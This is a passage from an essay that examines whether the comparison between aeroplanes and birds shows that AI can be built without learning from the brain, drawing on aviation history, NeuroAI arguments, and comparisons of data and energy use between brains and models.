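| Flapping machine | Air flowing over beating wings | Models in the 1870s; brief flights with a pilot in 2006 and 2010 | Small drones, research |

Goertzel's aeroplanes, helicopters, blimps and rockets rely on three physical principles between them. Aeroplanes and helicopters fly on the same principle as birds. A blimp, which is an airship without a rigid frame, floats for the same reason a cork does. A rocket pushes against the gas it throws out behind it and needs no air.

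Theory played a different part in each. The Montgolfier brothers, whose hot-air balloon carried two men over Paris in November 1783, believed that smoke contained a special light gas. Ten days later Jacques Charles flew there under a balloon filled with hydrogen, which he chose because chemists had already measured how light it was. In rocketry the central equation was decades ahead of spaceflight. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published it in 1903, a few months before the Wrights flew:

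$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

The rocket equation gives the speed a rocket gains, $\Delta v$, from its exhaust speed, $v_e$, and its mass before and after burning its fuel, $m_0$ and $m_1$. Long before anyone could build a rocket that reached orbit, people could work out from the equation that it would have to be mostly fuel.

Helicopters worked as toys for more than a century before one could usefully carry a person. In 1878 the Wrights' father brought home a toy helicopter driven by rubber bands, and the boys built larger and larger copies that flew less and less well. They later wrote that they had not known then that doubling the size of such a machine required eight times the power. Full-sized helicopters needed lighter engines and a way to control a rotor whose blades meet the air faster on one side than on the other.

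Ornithopters, the flapping-wing aircraft that most resemble birds, took longest to develop. In 2006 a piloted Canadian ornithopter flew for about 14 seconds with help from a small jet engine. In 2010 another, powered by its pilot's muscles, flew for about 19 seconds after being towed into the air. Flapping has worked better in aircraft the size of small birds. In 2011 the American company AeroVironment demonstrated a radio-controlled hummingbird that weighed 19 grams and could hover, fly forwards and backwards, and carry a camera.

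## Whether the comparison of flight with intelligence holds

People have compared thinking machines with flying machines since at least 1960, mostly to argue that a machine can do what an animal does without working in the same way. The history of aviation can confirm or correct the part of that argument about flight, but the step from flight to intelligence needs separate support.

### Who has used the analogy, and for what

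Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation wrote *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* in 1960. The anthology *Creative Computing* (1977) adapted his essay together with the introduction to the book that reprinted it. According to this version, natural laws hold a bird up, not the hand of God. People came to understand aerodynamics, so they may also come to understand how the brain processes information, and could then reproduce its abilities in a computer. This argument that thinking machines are possible assumes that their builders will understand the brain first. Later writers used the same comparison to argue that AI could be built without reference to the brain.

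In *Time Is*, a 1964 talk to a military electronics conference, Howard Campaigne credited flight to two components "unknown in nature", the propeller and the internal combustion engine. He said the people who developed them cared more about engines than about imitating birds. He advised AI researchers to start from the machine and find out what limits it, because human abilities were much less well understood than people supposed. Maurice Wilkes, who had built one of the first practical computers at Cambridge, went further in 1968. In a passage reproduced by AZ Quotes, he wrote that engineers inspired by how animals work had usually been misled, and gave flapping flying machines as his example.

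By the 1990s, writers usually used the flight comparison to argue against the Turing test. Turing had proposed the test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think. In it, a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) described an equivalent test for flight, which a machine would pass if nobody could tell it from a bird by the way it flew. Hayes and Ford argued that a program would have to hide any talent that people lack, such as very fast arithmetic, to pass Turing's test, and compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* (1997), Whitby repeated a comparison that he and a colleague had first published in 1987. He thought that direct imitation had been fairly fruitless in flight and was proving so in AI.

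Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the best-known version of this comparison in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. They wrote that artificial flight succeeded when people "stopped imitating birds" and took up wind tunnels and aerodynamics. They added that aeronautics textbooks don't define the field's goal as building a machine that pigeons would mistake for a pigeon.

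Brooks drew a different moral in a parable in his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*. Some flight researchers from the 1890s travel by time machine to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They go home sure that artificial flight is possible and try to duplicate what they saw, mainly the seats and the double-paned windows. A few of them had glimpsed an engine with its cover off and can think of nothing else. The engine was a joke about neural network researchers, which reads differently now that neural networks are widely used. The flight researchers have a working aeroplane to copy but still go wrong, because they copy what they can see from their seats. Brooks was criticising colleagues who began with the abilities people notice in themselves, such as abstract reasoning. He wanted them to start by building simple robots that could cope with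 the real world.

More recent writers have used the analogy for different purposes. Dresden Codak's *Artificial Flight and Other Myths* (2010) satirises AI sceptics through a bird who defines true flight as feathered and flapping, refuses to count bats and insects, and dismisses artificial flight as little more than fantasy. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used birds and planes in 2021 to question what the brain's complexity implies about how hard AGI is to build. *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) argues that AI need not think like people in every respect but may still gain from an understanding of human thought, as aviation gained from studying birds.

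These writers mean different things by imitation. Hayes, Ford and Whitby mainly attacked programs that try to pass for people in conversation. Banerjee means human ways of reasoning, and Wilkes means the physical workings of animals. A program need not work like a brain to pass Turing's test, and working like one would not guarantee a pass. Russell and Norvig's sentence comes from their discussion of the Turing test, so it gives little support for ignoring neuroscience, although engineers often quote it that way. Ford did extend the argument to the inner workings of thought. Science News' *Mind-Expanding Machines* reports his view that modelling computers on human thought may be too hard a way to discover the principles of intelligence, and calls this a controversial position within AI.

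### The argument in four steps

With the rhetoric removed, the argument runs as follows:

1. Flight does not depend on the way birds do it.
2. Aeroplanes succeeded because their builders used the principles of flight and dropped the bird's mechanism.
3. Intelligence, in the same way, does not depend on how brains produce it.
4. Therefore AI need not copy the brain.

The flight analogy's conclusion is that engineers need not copy the brain's mechanism in a machine. They may still benefit from studying how the brain works. Lilienthal's study of storks gave him a curved wing that worked, although the machines he built to copy their flapping did not. Studying a mechanism can also show an engineer which parts to leave out. Even if copying the brain is unnecessary, it may still be the quickest route to artificial general intelligence.

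Some people defend a stronger conclusion, that AI researchers need not study the brain at all. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) quotes a refrain it describes as common among AI researchers: "Engineers don't study birds to build better planes". Zador is a neuroscientist, and his 26 co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who helped to create modern neural networks. They have an interest in disputing this refrain, because they want governments to fund NeuroAI, research that looks to neuroscience for principles to use in AI.

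Their first objection is that pioneers of aviation did study birds, and some engineers still do. This is correct, and it refutes the refrain as a statement about the past. It does not refute the conclusion about copying, or show that the pioneers had to study birds. The Wrights' lift measurements and propeller, for instance, came from other sources. Conversely, Wilkes concluded that studying animals misleads engineers, but the flapping machines he cited show only that copying animals misled them.

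### What aviation does and does not confirm

The first step is true, at least for the flights that aeroplanes make. It would be false only under a definition of flight like the satirical bird's. Engineers also did not need to understand how animals fly. Decades after jets began crossing the Atlantic, the National Wildlife Federation reported that what an animal does when it flies "has remained elusive".

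The second step needs more correction. Aviation dropped the flapping of birds, but Lilienthal took his aerofoil, the cross-section that makes a wing lift well, from storks. Hayes and Ford say instead that nobody discovered the aerofoil in nature. They reason that a bird's wing is too complicated and flexible to suggest the idea, though anyone who already knows about aerofoils can recognise one in a gull.

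The phrase "the principles of flight" also overstates what the builders knew. Whitby credits the Wrights' success to their thoroughness and says that others failed by building on incomplete theory. But the Wrights' theory was also incomplete, because nobody could yet explain the lift recorded in their tables.

Aircraft designers also had a practical reason to give up flapping. As Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* explains, muscles pull, whereas an internal combustion engine turns a shaft. Converting that rotation into flapping would almost certainly have required heavy machinery such as a large gearbox, and probably several sets of it, because many muscles control a bird's complicated wing movements. Flapping was therefore a poor choice for aircraft with engines, even though it suits animals with muscles. Engineers might depart from the brain's method for a similar reason,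 because computer chips do easily what nerve cells do badly, and vice versa. That would be a sound decision, but it wouldn't show whether the brain's method is a good one.

A more accurate second step would be that aeroplanes succeeded because their builders kept the curved wing, replaced flapping with an engine and propeller, and measured what they could not explain.

Hayes and Ford say that when nobody knew why birds could fly, it made sense to copy as much of the bird as possible, if only to find out which features mattered. The beak, for example, might have been needed for stability. They thought that AI had passed this stage by 1995. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience*, a commentary on the paper by Zador and colleagues, disputes that. It argues that engineers could depart from birds only because they had a science of aerodynamics that covered both birds and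 aeroplanes. It says that AI left neuroscience too early because no comparable science covers brains and computers. It adds that arguing for fixed wings in the early twentieth century on the grounds that there was no need to follow biology would have been nonsense.

Cayley proposed a fixed wing a century before anyone could calculate its lift from theory, but he did have a diagram of the separate forces on it. A weaker form of the commentary's claim therefore still holds. To depart from the bird's design, engineers needed to know what functions its wings performed so that they could assign them to different parts. It is debatable whether AI researchers have an equivalent list of the brain's functions.

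### Which similarities matter

Paul Bartha, a philosopher of science, proposed two conditions for a good argument from analogy in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010). First, in the familiar case, there must be a definite connection between the features that both cases share and the further feature to be inferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would prevent it. A long list of resemblances counts for little by itself. Flight and thought both occur in nature, and sceptics declared both impossible for machines, but neither fact helps explain why a fixed wing works.

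The principle of flight is easy to state: air moving over a suitably shaped wing lifts it. The Wrights' lift formula does not depend on what drives the wing forward, whether muscles, a propeller, or a person running downhill. Aircraft could do without flapping because something else supplied the airspeed.

The third step is therefore sound if intelligence has a counterpart to moving air, a process that is enough to produce intelligence and that machinery unlike a brain can carry out. Hayes and Ford propose computation. They compare the psychology of human thought to the study of natural flight, AI to aeronautical engineering, and computer science to aerodynamic theory. In a later talk, Ford (2019) also argued that the laws of thought apply to any reasoner, human or machine, just as the laws of aerodynamics apply to any wing, but he said only that computation is "perhaps" the air.

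There is good evidence for part of this. Cash registers can add without brains, and Banerjee gives the more impressive examples of AlphaGo, which found new strategies in the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. These examples show, without relying on the analogy with flight, that some abilities do not depend on human ways of thinking. But both programs do one kind of task, and the third step is about intelligence in general.

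Computation is also much vaguer than airflow. A designer could use the lift formula to work out how large a wing to build, but someone who accepts that thinking is computation still has to find out which computation. Whitby wrote that AI needs an account of intelligence that refers to neither humans nor machines, just as aerodynamics describes flight without referring to birds, but he could point only to tentative attempts at one.

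If thinking is computation, though, it could run on silicon chips and would not depend on brain tissue. It might still depend on how the brain organises its computing, just as a carbon-fibre ornithopter has no feathers or muscle but still flies by flapping. People who use the flight analogy against neuroscience need intelligence to work without that organisation, as aeroplanes fly without flapping. The claim that thinking is computation implies only that intelligence does not need brain tissue. This seems to me the weakest point in the whole argument.

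Flight is also an example that favours the engineering-driven route. Drug makers produce insulin by putting the human gene for it into bacteria or yeast, because living cells assemble proteins far better than a chemical plant does. Anyone who reasoned from insulin instead of aeroplanes would advise engineers to adopt the biological machinery whole.

Banerjee raises a possible difference of the kind Bartha's second condition rules out. Well-understood physical laws constrain flight, while intelligence is closely tied to goals, values and context. The analogy would fail if goals and values required something like a brain, but Banerjee does not argue that they do. His concern is relevant to which kind of AI people should want, because they want it to be safe and comprehensible as well as effective, and a machine that reasons like a human may be easier to understand.

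Brooks's later flight analogy meets neither of Bartha's conditions. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks compares deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to the engine that made powered flight possible. He compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improvement to winged aircraft will achieve. Somebody will have to invent the equivalent of rockets. Wings can't reach the Moon because there is no air on the way, but Brooks identifies nothing comparable that current AI will run out of. He says openly that he held the belief before he found the analogy, which illustrates his view but gives others no reason to share it.

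### Bird-level flight and human-level intelligence

Zador and colleagues' second objection, which they consider more fundamental, is that a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human-level intelligence, whereas aeronautical engineers do not aim for "bird-level" flight. Aeroplanes beat birds at speed, range and cargo, just as computers beat people at calculating prime numbers. But if engineers wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch, they would be wise to study closely how birds do it. By the same reasoning, researchers who want a machine with an animal's practical common sense should learn from animals.

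The comparison between birds and aeroplanes does come out differently from one task to the next.

| Measure | Birds | Aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in level flight | About 110 km/h (common swift) | About 900 km/h (airliner); over 3,500 km/h (SR-71 spy plane) |
| Distance without landing or refuelling | 13,560 km (bar-tailed godwit, 2022) | About 40,000 km (Voyager, 1986) |
| Time in the air | About ten months (common swift) | Nine days (Voyager); about two months (solar-powered drones) |
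| Load | A few kilograms (large eagle) | Over 100 tonnes (Boeing 747 freighter) |
| Energy to move 1 kg of total weight 1 km | About 2.1 kJ (godwit) | About 1.8 kJ (Boeing 747) |
| Landing on a branch | Routine | Small experimental craft only |

The energy figures are rough estimates. A young godwit may set out weighing about 370 grams, of which some 200 grams are fat. If it burns all the fat, at 39 kilojoules a gram, its average weight on the way is about 0.27 kilograms:

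$$\frac{200 \times 39 \text{ kJ}}{0.27 \text{ kg} \times 13{,}560 \text{ km}} \approx 2.1 \text{ kJ per kg per km}$$

A Boeing 747-400 on a long flight burns about 170 tonnes of fuel over 13,000 kilometres, at 43,000 kilojoules a kilogram, and weighs about 310 tonnes on average:

$$\frac{170{,}000 \times 43{,}000 \text{ kJ}}{310{,}000 \text{ kg} \times 13{,}000 \text{ km}} \approx 1.8 \text{ kJ per kg per km}$$

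On this measure the two are about level, although the airliner travels some 18 times as fast. Ignoring weight, the airliner uses about a million times as much energy per kilometre. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used measures both with and without weight when it compared flying animals with aircraft. If only the weight of passengers and luggage counts, about 40 tonnes, the airliner's figure rises to 14 kilojoules, but a godwit cannot carry passengers. No single measure of efficient flight is correct, because the choice depends on what someone wants to move.

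Birds are still clearly better than aircraft at manoeuvring. Christina Harvey and her colleagues found that most birds can reshape their wings in mid-air to switch between smooth flight, like a passenger plane's, and acrobatics (Quanta Magazine, *Geometric Analysis Reveals How Birds Mastered Flight*, 2022). For most of the history of aviation, nobody understood the mechanics of this well enough to copy it.

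Perching is a small test of the advice from Zador and colleagues. In 2010, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a foam glider to land on a wire by stalling at the last moment, as birds do, but they worked out the control by computer from measurements of the glider. In 2021, a Stanford team fitted a four-rotor drone with legs modelled on a peregrine falcon's, which let it grip branches. Both teams learned from birds, the second much more literally, and neither machine had flapping wings.

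Hayes and Ford used almost the same example 27 years before Zador and colleagues. They wrote that aeroplanes fly at three times the speed of sound, but doubted that one would ever land on a branch or scoop a fish from the sea. They concluded that researchers should stop measuring AI against people. So the two groups largely agree about aircraft but disagree about what AI is for.

An engineer can reply that "human-level" sets a standard of performance and leaves the means open, just as the goal of carrying 400 people across the Atlantic doesn't specify wings. That is true, but AGI is distinguished by its breadth, and aircraft do badly on breadth. Airliners cross oceans, helicopters hover and a few drones perch, but nobody has built one machine that does everything a hawk does in the air. If general intelligence is more like a hawk's full range of abilities than like speed or cargo capacity,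 aviation has not yet succeeded at the comparable task, and its history can't show how to succeed at it.

An engineer might say that separate machines are good enough. Whitby would have agreed. He wanted AI to produce "intellectual tools", and thought many of its most useful applications would neither replace nor imitate natural intelligence. That is a reasonable goal for AI, but it means giving up on generality.

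Zador and colleagues set a goal that is open to the old complaint about beaks and feathers. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of the living one. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Hayes and Ford had objected that tests of this sort cannot register partial success. Zador and colleagues address this with a series of tests that begins with worms and flies and works up to primates. They don't address the other half of the complaint, which is that a machine indistinguishable from a beaver would need the beaver's limitations as well as its skill. It is hard to see why an engineer would want those limitations.

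### The catapult

Dileep George, who co-founded the AI company Vicarious, turned the flight analogy against engineers who ignore the brain. He imagined a researcher who defines flight by a numerical objective, tries to maximise it, and builds a catapult.

Suppose that the objective is distance through the air. A large medieval trebuchet could throw a stone about 300 metres. The Wrights' longest flight of 1903 covered about 260 metres, so the trebuchet wins. It has excellent prospects, too. Without air resistance, a stone thrown at 45 degrees with speed $v$ lands at a distance

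$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the distance. The researcher could publish a graph of steady improvement for years, and truthfully report that birds had contributed nothing to it. But nothing in the design produces lift, and no amount of improvement will add any.

The obvious remedy is to choose a better objective. Time aloft separates the stone, which is in the air for about 8 seconds, from the Wrights' aeroplane, which stayed up for 59, but a powerful enough gun could keep a projectile up for longer. Sponsors of early aviation found a more robust rule. In January 1908 Henri Farman won a prize of 50,000 francs in France for flying a one-kilometre circuit back to his starting point, which no projectile can do. Numerical objectives therefore served aviation well when people chose them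 sensibly. An AI developer can defend numerical objectives in the same way, and test a system on so many different tasks that no trick would succeed at all of them.

The sponsors could choose sensibly because they knew what they wanted a flying machine to do, and flight is easy to recognise. Anyone who watched the trebuchet would say that it had thrown the stone, and no graph would change their mind. This is the main reply to George, and it weakens his story as an argument about AI. Readers accept the story because they can see that a trebuchet doesn't fly, but the two sides disagree about whether a given AI system is like the trebuchet. The reply also weakens his opponents' case, because the aviation pioneers could try whatever worked when they were able to tell that it had worked.

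Judgements of intelligence are much less stable than judgements of flight. Hayes and Ford recall that Pascal's mechanical calculator astonished European scholars, who had regarded arithmetic as a talent that few humans possessed. People found the early chatbot ELIZA quite human at first, but later judges learned to treat any resemblance to ELIZA as the sign of a machine. Some judges at the Loebner competition, a contest based on the Turing test, even mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-written paragraphs full of information.

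## The argument for learning from the brain

George's catapult analogy is a warning against ignoring the brain, but it doesn't explain what engineers would gain by studying it. Supporters of brain-inspired AI usually give three reasons to study the brain, and a reader can accept any one of them without the other two. The first is that knowledge of the brain would narrow the search for a workable design. The second is that animals have practical skills that machines lack. The third is that people learn from much less experience than machines and use much less energy.

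### Where to look for a design

Hassabis and colleagues argue that there are enormously many ways to design a thinking machine, and they expect very few of them to produce human-level general intelligence. The human brain is the only proof that any design can. They therefore want researchers to study how human and animal brains work and use the findings to direct the search for a design that works.

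A simple model shows when this advice would save time. Suppose that $M$ out of $N$ possible designs work, and that an engineer tries designs at random. Success takes $N/M$ tries on average. Now suppose that knowledge of the brain picks out a smaller group of $n$ designs, of which $m$ work. Searching only that group is quicker if

$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{M}{N}$$

If ten designs in a million work, an engineer choosing at random needs about 100,000 tries to find one. If studying the brain narrows the search to 10,000 designs, of which only the brain's own works, the engineer needs about 10,000. But if 1,000 of the million worked, random choice would take only about 1,000 tries, and searching the same 10,000 designs would take ten times as long.

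The figures are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on solutions being rare. Hassabis and colleagues say only that solutions are likely to be rare. Goertzel claims that several routes would work. If so, the argument is weaker, because knowing one solution helps an engineer less when there are many.

Engineers modify designs that already partly work rather than picking designs at random, and this can lead to systems very unlike any brain. The clearest case is the transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, which relies on the attention mechanism described earlier. Zador himself told Middlebrooks (2024), in *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, that transformers are "almost a counter-example" to the successes of NeuroAI, because they look very little like anything he expects to find in the brain.

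An existence proof also shows only that a goal is reachable, and there may be a better way to reach it. Birds gave the Wrights confidence that heavy things could fly, but the brothers used a propeller instead of flapping wings. Evolution worked under limits that engineers don't share. A brain has to grow from a single cell, pass through the birth canal and run on food. Its fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres per second, millions of times slower than signals in a wire. Nobody can copy what one brain has learned into another, as engineers routinely do with trained networks. Some features of the brain may be adaptations to these limits and useless in a machine without them.

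Hassabis and colleagues can reply that they never asked engineers to copy everything, but then somebody has to decide what to leave out. Zador and colleagues think the greatest difficulty in bringing the two fields together is working out which details of the brain's circuitry, physics and chemistry matter for AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, made a rough judgement of this sort in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thought the brain's folds probably don't matter and its neurons probably do. Most people would agree with him about the folds, but harder cases need a method for deciding what matters.

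### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understood completely. The machine was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari computers. Enthusiasts had reconstructed its wiring from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors. They treated the transistors as neurons and three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with every neuron in a human brain.

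First they disabled the transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. These transistors were not specialized for particular games. The chip carries out the same basic operations, such as adding two numbers, for every program, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor supports. A careless researcher could therefore mistake a transistor that Donkey Kong needs for one dedicated to that game.

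The other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched more often when the game drew a pixel of a certain brightness, much as some cells in the visual system respond to particular sights, but representing brightness was not their function. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves. A statistical technique for finding common patterns identified the clock that synchronizes the chip. But none of the methods revealed how transistors form logic gates, how gates form adders and memory registers, or how these carry out a program.

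Samuel Gershman, a Harvard neuroscientist, gives a reason to expect such failures. In a note to *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024), he recalls his earlier argument that there is no "innocent algorithm" for analysing data, meaning one that makes no assumptions. Anyone who searches recordings for patterns has already decided what sort of pattern to look for. Researchers therefore need an idea of what the brain might be computing before they can learn much about the principles of intelligence from neural data. Orville Wright made the same point with his remark about the magician. Gershman thinks that ideas have mostly flowed from AI to neuroscience.

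Kording later co-authored the paper by Zador and colleagues, so he evidently doesn't regard his study as a case against learning from the brain. He and Jonas were attacking the belief that more data and better statistics would be enough to understand it. Defenders of neuroscience can add that a brain is not much like a 6502. The chip's designers had no transistors to spare, so losing one often stops the chip from working, while brains lose neurons all the time and keep working. Methods that fail on the chip might therefore do better on a brain. This is hard to check because nobody knows the right answers for the brain, which is why Jonas and Kording used a chip.

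Work on fruit flies offers a better reply. In 2024 Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured wiring of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The wiring diagram left the strength of the connections and the speed of the cells' responses partly unknown, so they assumed that the circuit's purpose was to detect motion and trained the network to do it. The trained network predicted how individual types of cell respond, and its predictions agreed with the findings of 26 earlier studies. This answers Gershman's objection while accepting its point, because the researchers started from a hypothesis about what the circuit was for. The work succeeded in explaining how flies detect motion, but engineers already had ways to detect it.

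### What animals can do

Zador and colleagues argue that AI researchers have paid too much attention to the abilities that seem most human. They quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, which works only because much older skills of sensing and moving support it. If he was right, most of the work of building general intelligence is in matching what animals can do, and the remaining step to human intelligence would be comparatively small. That would help neuroscientists, who can study mice in far more detail than people.

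Their embodied Turing test would organise this work. Researchers film a real animal's behaviour and model its body in a physics simulator, including its muscles, tendons and paws. They then design an artificial brain to control the simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. The test can also use a robot, but a simulated animal is cheaper and needs no repairs. The tests for different species would share as much as possible, because almost all animals move towards food and away from danger, and Zador and colleagues expect a system that imitates one species well to adapt easily to others.

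Animals also have to cope with the unexpected. Zador and colleagues say that a self-driving car can't recognise that a crate falling off a lorry is dangerous unless its training included such accidents. A car trained to avoid crates may swerve to avoid an empty plastic bag. Animals, by contrast, are born with most of the skills they need or acquire them quickly. Neuroscience might help by showing how nervous systems divide the control of movement. For example, lower levels can keep working without signals from higher ones, and practice turns slow, planned movements into fast reflexes.

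In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that nobody had built an effective system that could walk to a shelf, take down a chess set, set up the pieces and play. Robots have since come closer to this. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, although they often made mistakes. The company had taken a model trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. The improvement therefore came mostly from methods that had already worked for LLMs.

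Some recent robots can reproduce a single animal skill. In July 2026, engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and EPFL, a Swiss university, presented a robot that swims under water, breaks through the surface and flies away, using only its flapping wings. They designed it partly to study how birds such as puffins do this, according to sUAS News' *A flapping robot swims and flies like a diving bird* (2026). Small diving birds beat their wings about ten times a second in air and four times a second in water. The robot beats its wings 5 to 11 times a second in air and no more than 6 times a second in water, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Bird-inspired robot swims, plunges, and flies using flapping wings*.

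Diving birds also partly fold their wings under water. The engineers instead made the wings flexible, so that water bends them and reduces the distance the tips travel by 60 to 90 per cent. Small wings swam fastest, at 0.95 metres a second, but had to beat close to the motor's limit to fly. Very soft wings swam well but couldn't produce enough lift in air. A medium size and stiffness worked best overall. Unlike the robot, a real puffin also has to find fish, catch them and take them home to a chick.

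An insect-sized MIT robot is further from operating independently. It weighs about 750 milligrams and can turn ten somersaults in 11 seconds. The researchers' first controller planned each manoeuvre by calculation, which was too slow to use in flight, so they trained a small neural network to imitate its decisions. Unlike a fly, which carries its own sensors, brain and fuel, the robot still depends on outside equipment to track its position, according to Centrum.cz's *Robot váží méně než kancelářská sponka a udělá deset přemetů*, a Czech report on the project.

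Animal bodies influenced the design of both machines, but the accounts of them mention no findings about nervous systems. These examples support the general idea that engineers should study animals more than they support the specific case for NeuroAI.

The order in which AI has advanced also casts doubt on Moravec's claim. Computers could play chess, write programs and hold a conversation before they could clear a table. If abstract thought depends on an animal's practical skills, LLMs should not reason as well as they do. A defender might answer that LLMs get those skills indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text had bodies and described the world they lived in. That is plausible, but it means that engineers can give a system at least some of those skills without first building an artificial mouse. How much the missing skills matter also depends on the definition of AGI.

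### Energy

A human brain uses about 20 watts, and Zador and colleagues compare this with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. Over the first 20 years of a person's life, the brain uses roughly

$$20 \text{ W} \times 175{,}000 \text{ h} = 3.5 \text{ MWh}$$

Training GPT-3 therefore took nearly 300 times as much energy as a human brain uses before adulthood. GPT-3 is small by present standards, so the gap has grown.

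However, a company trains a model once and then serves millions of people with copies of it, while every human brain has to learn from scratch. Once trained, a model may already use less energy than a brain to write a short answer. In August 2025 Google reported that a typical text request to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. Few people could write a useful answer to a difficult question in that time. Google's figure excludes training, and long tasks use far more energy.

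Zador and colleagues attribute much of the brain's energy efficiency to the way neurons communicate. A neuron uses several orders of magnitude more energy when it sends a pulse than when it is silent, and cells in the cortex may send less than one pulse a second on average. The brain also works even though some connections between neurons pass on only one message in ten. An ordinary digital chip would gain little from imitating this sparse signalling, because representing a zero instead of a one saves far less energy than a neuron saves by staying silent. Experimental chips that use pulses have needed far less energy on some tasks. Engineers might therefore have to copy some of the brain's hardware to match its efficiency, and Hassabis and colleagues consider hardware the least relevant level to copy.

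When Harvard set up its Kempner Institute to study natural and artificial intelligence, Gershman suggested that the directors limit its computing to the power used by a light bulb if they really wanted biologically inspired AI. They did not take his advice. Researchers with plenty of electricity have little reason to look for methods that use less.

### How many words a child hears

The gap in data is larger than the gap in energy. BabyLM, an annual competition that was still running in 2025, challenges researchers to train language models on at most 100 million words. The organisers chose that limit as a generous estimate of what a child hears by about the age of 13. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A token is a short piece of text, and in English averages about three-quarters of a word. The ratio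 is

$$\frac{36 \times 10^{12} \times 0.75}{100 \times 10^{6}} = 270{,}000$$

A model like Qwen3 has therefore processed about as many words as 270,000 children hear in total. This figure is rough and overstates how much more efficiently children learn. Qwen3's training covered 119 languages and a great deal of computer code, and the model can repeat far more about law or chemistry than any teenager knows. The gap would be much smaller if we counted only the words needed to learn one language.

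The first BabyLM competition, in 2023, provided some evidence about how to close this gap. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by giving their models simple sentences before harder ones, which mostly didn't help. The winners improved an existing network design, and their model beat some models trained on trillions of words on the competition's language tests. This shows that engineers can greatly reduce the data a model needs without studying the brain. It doesn't show that a modern assistant could be trained on only as much text as a child encounters, because the tests covered grammar and understanding more than knowledge.

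Children also learn from more than words. Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received about $10^{14}$ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. By that count, children don't learn from less data than the models do. But blind children learn to talk and reason without visual data, so vision can't explain most of why children need so much less text.

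### What a child is born with

A stronger objection is that a newborn's brain isn't a blank network, since evolution has shaped it for more than 500 million years. On this view, all of an LLM's training should be compared with evolution and childhood together, and a child learns quickly because most of the learning happened during evolution.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge a baby can inherit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, which at two bits each comes to about 0.8 gigabytes. Zador and colleagues estimate that the brain has a hundred billion neurons, each connected to thousands of others, which makes at least $10^{14}$ connections. Storing even one bit per connection would take about 16,000 times the capacity of the entire genome. Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck. The genome must instead contain compact rules for growing a brain and getting it to learn,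 and these might be what AI researchers want to find. But compact rules can still give a learner an enormous head start, so the calculation only weakens the objection.

Sutskever answered the same objection in his 2025 interview. He accepted that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But he thought language, mathematics and programming were too recent for that explanation, and people still learn them from far fewer examples than a model needs. He concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning, and he took human learning as proof that such a method is possible. His argument is strongest for programming, which is less than a century old, and weaker for language, which people have used long enough for evolution to have adapted their brains to it.

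Adam Marblestone, who studies ways of mapping brains and also signed the paper by Zador and colleagues, put more emphasis on what is inborn. Web Directions' *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* summarises an interview in which he argued that AI researchers have neglected the brain's loss functions, the measures of error that training reduces. An LLM starts with one simple loss function, its error in predicting text. Marblestone suspects that evolution gave the brain many, which guide different regions at different stages of growth. In his account, they come from a "steering subsystem" much like the innate drives Byrnes describes.

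Sutskever had asked how genes could make people care about their reputation, which no sense organ detects. A liking for sugar is much easier to explain, because the tongue can detect sugar. Marblestone's answer, which he took from Byrnes, starts with crude inborn reactions, such as flinching at something that scuttles like a spider. The part of the brain that learns comes to predict the flinch, and then predicts it for anything it has learned to connect with spiders, including the word "spider". Reactions to other people's faces and voices could grow into a concern for reputation in a similar way.

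If Marblestone is right, the inborn part of a child's ability is a reason to study the brain, since engineers could look for its loss functions and borrow them. He also says the hardest part is that nobody has a list of these functions. Gershman's warning about inferring principles from data applies to them too.

### Flapping Airplanes

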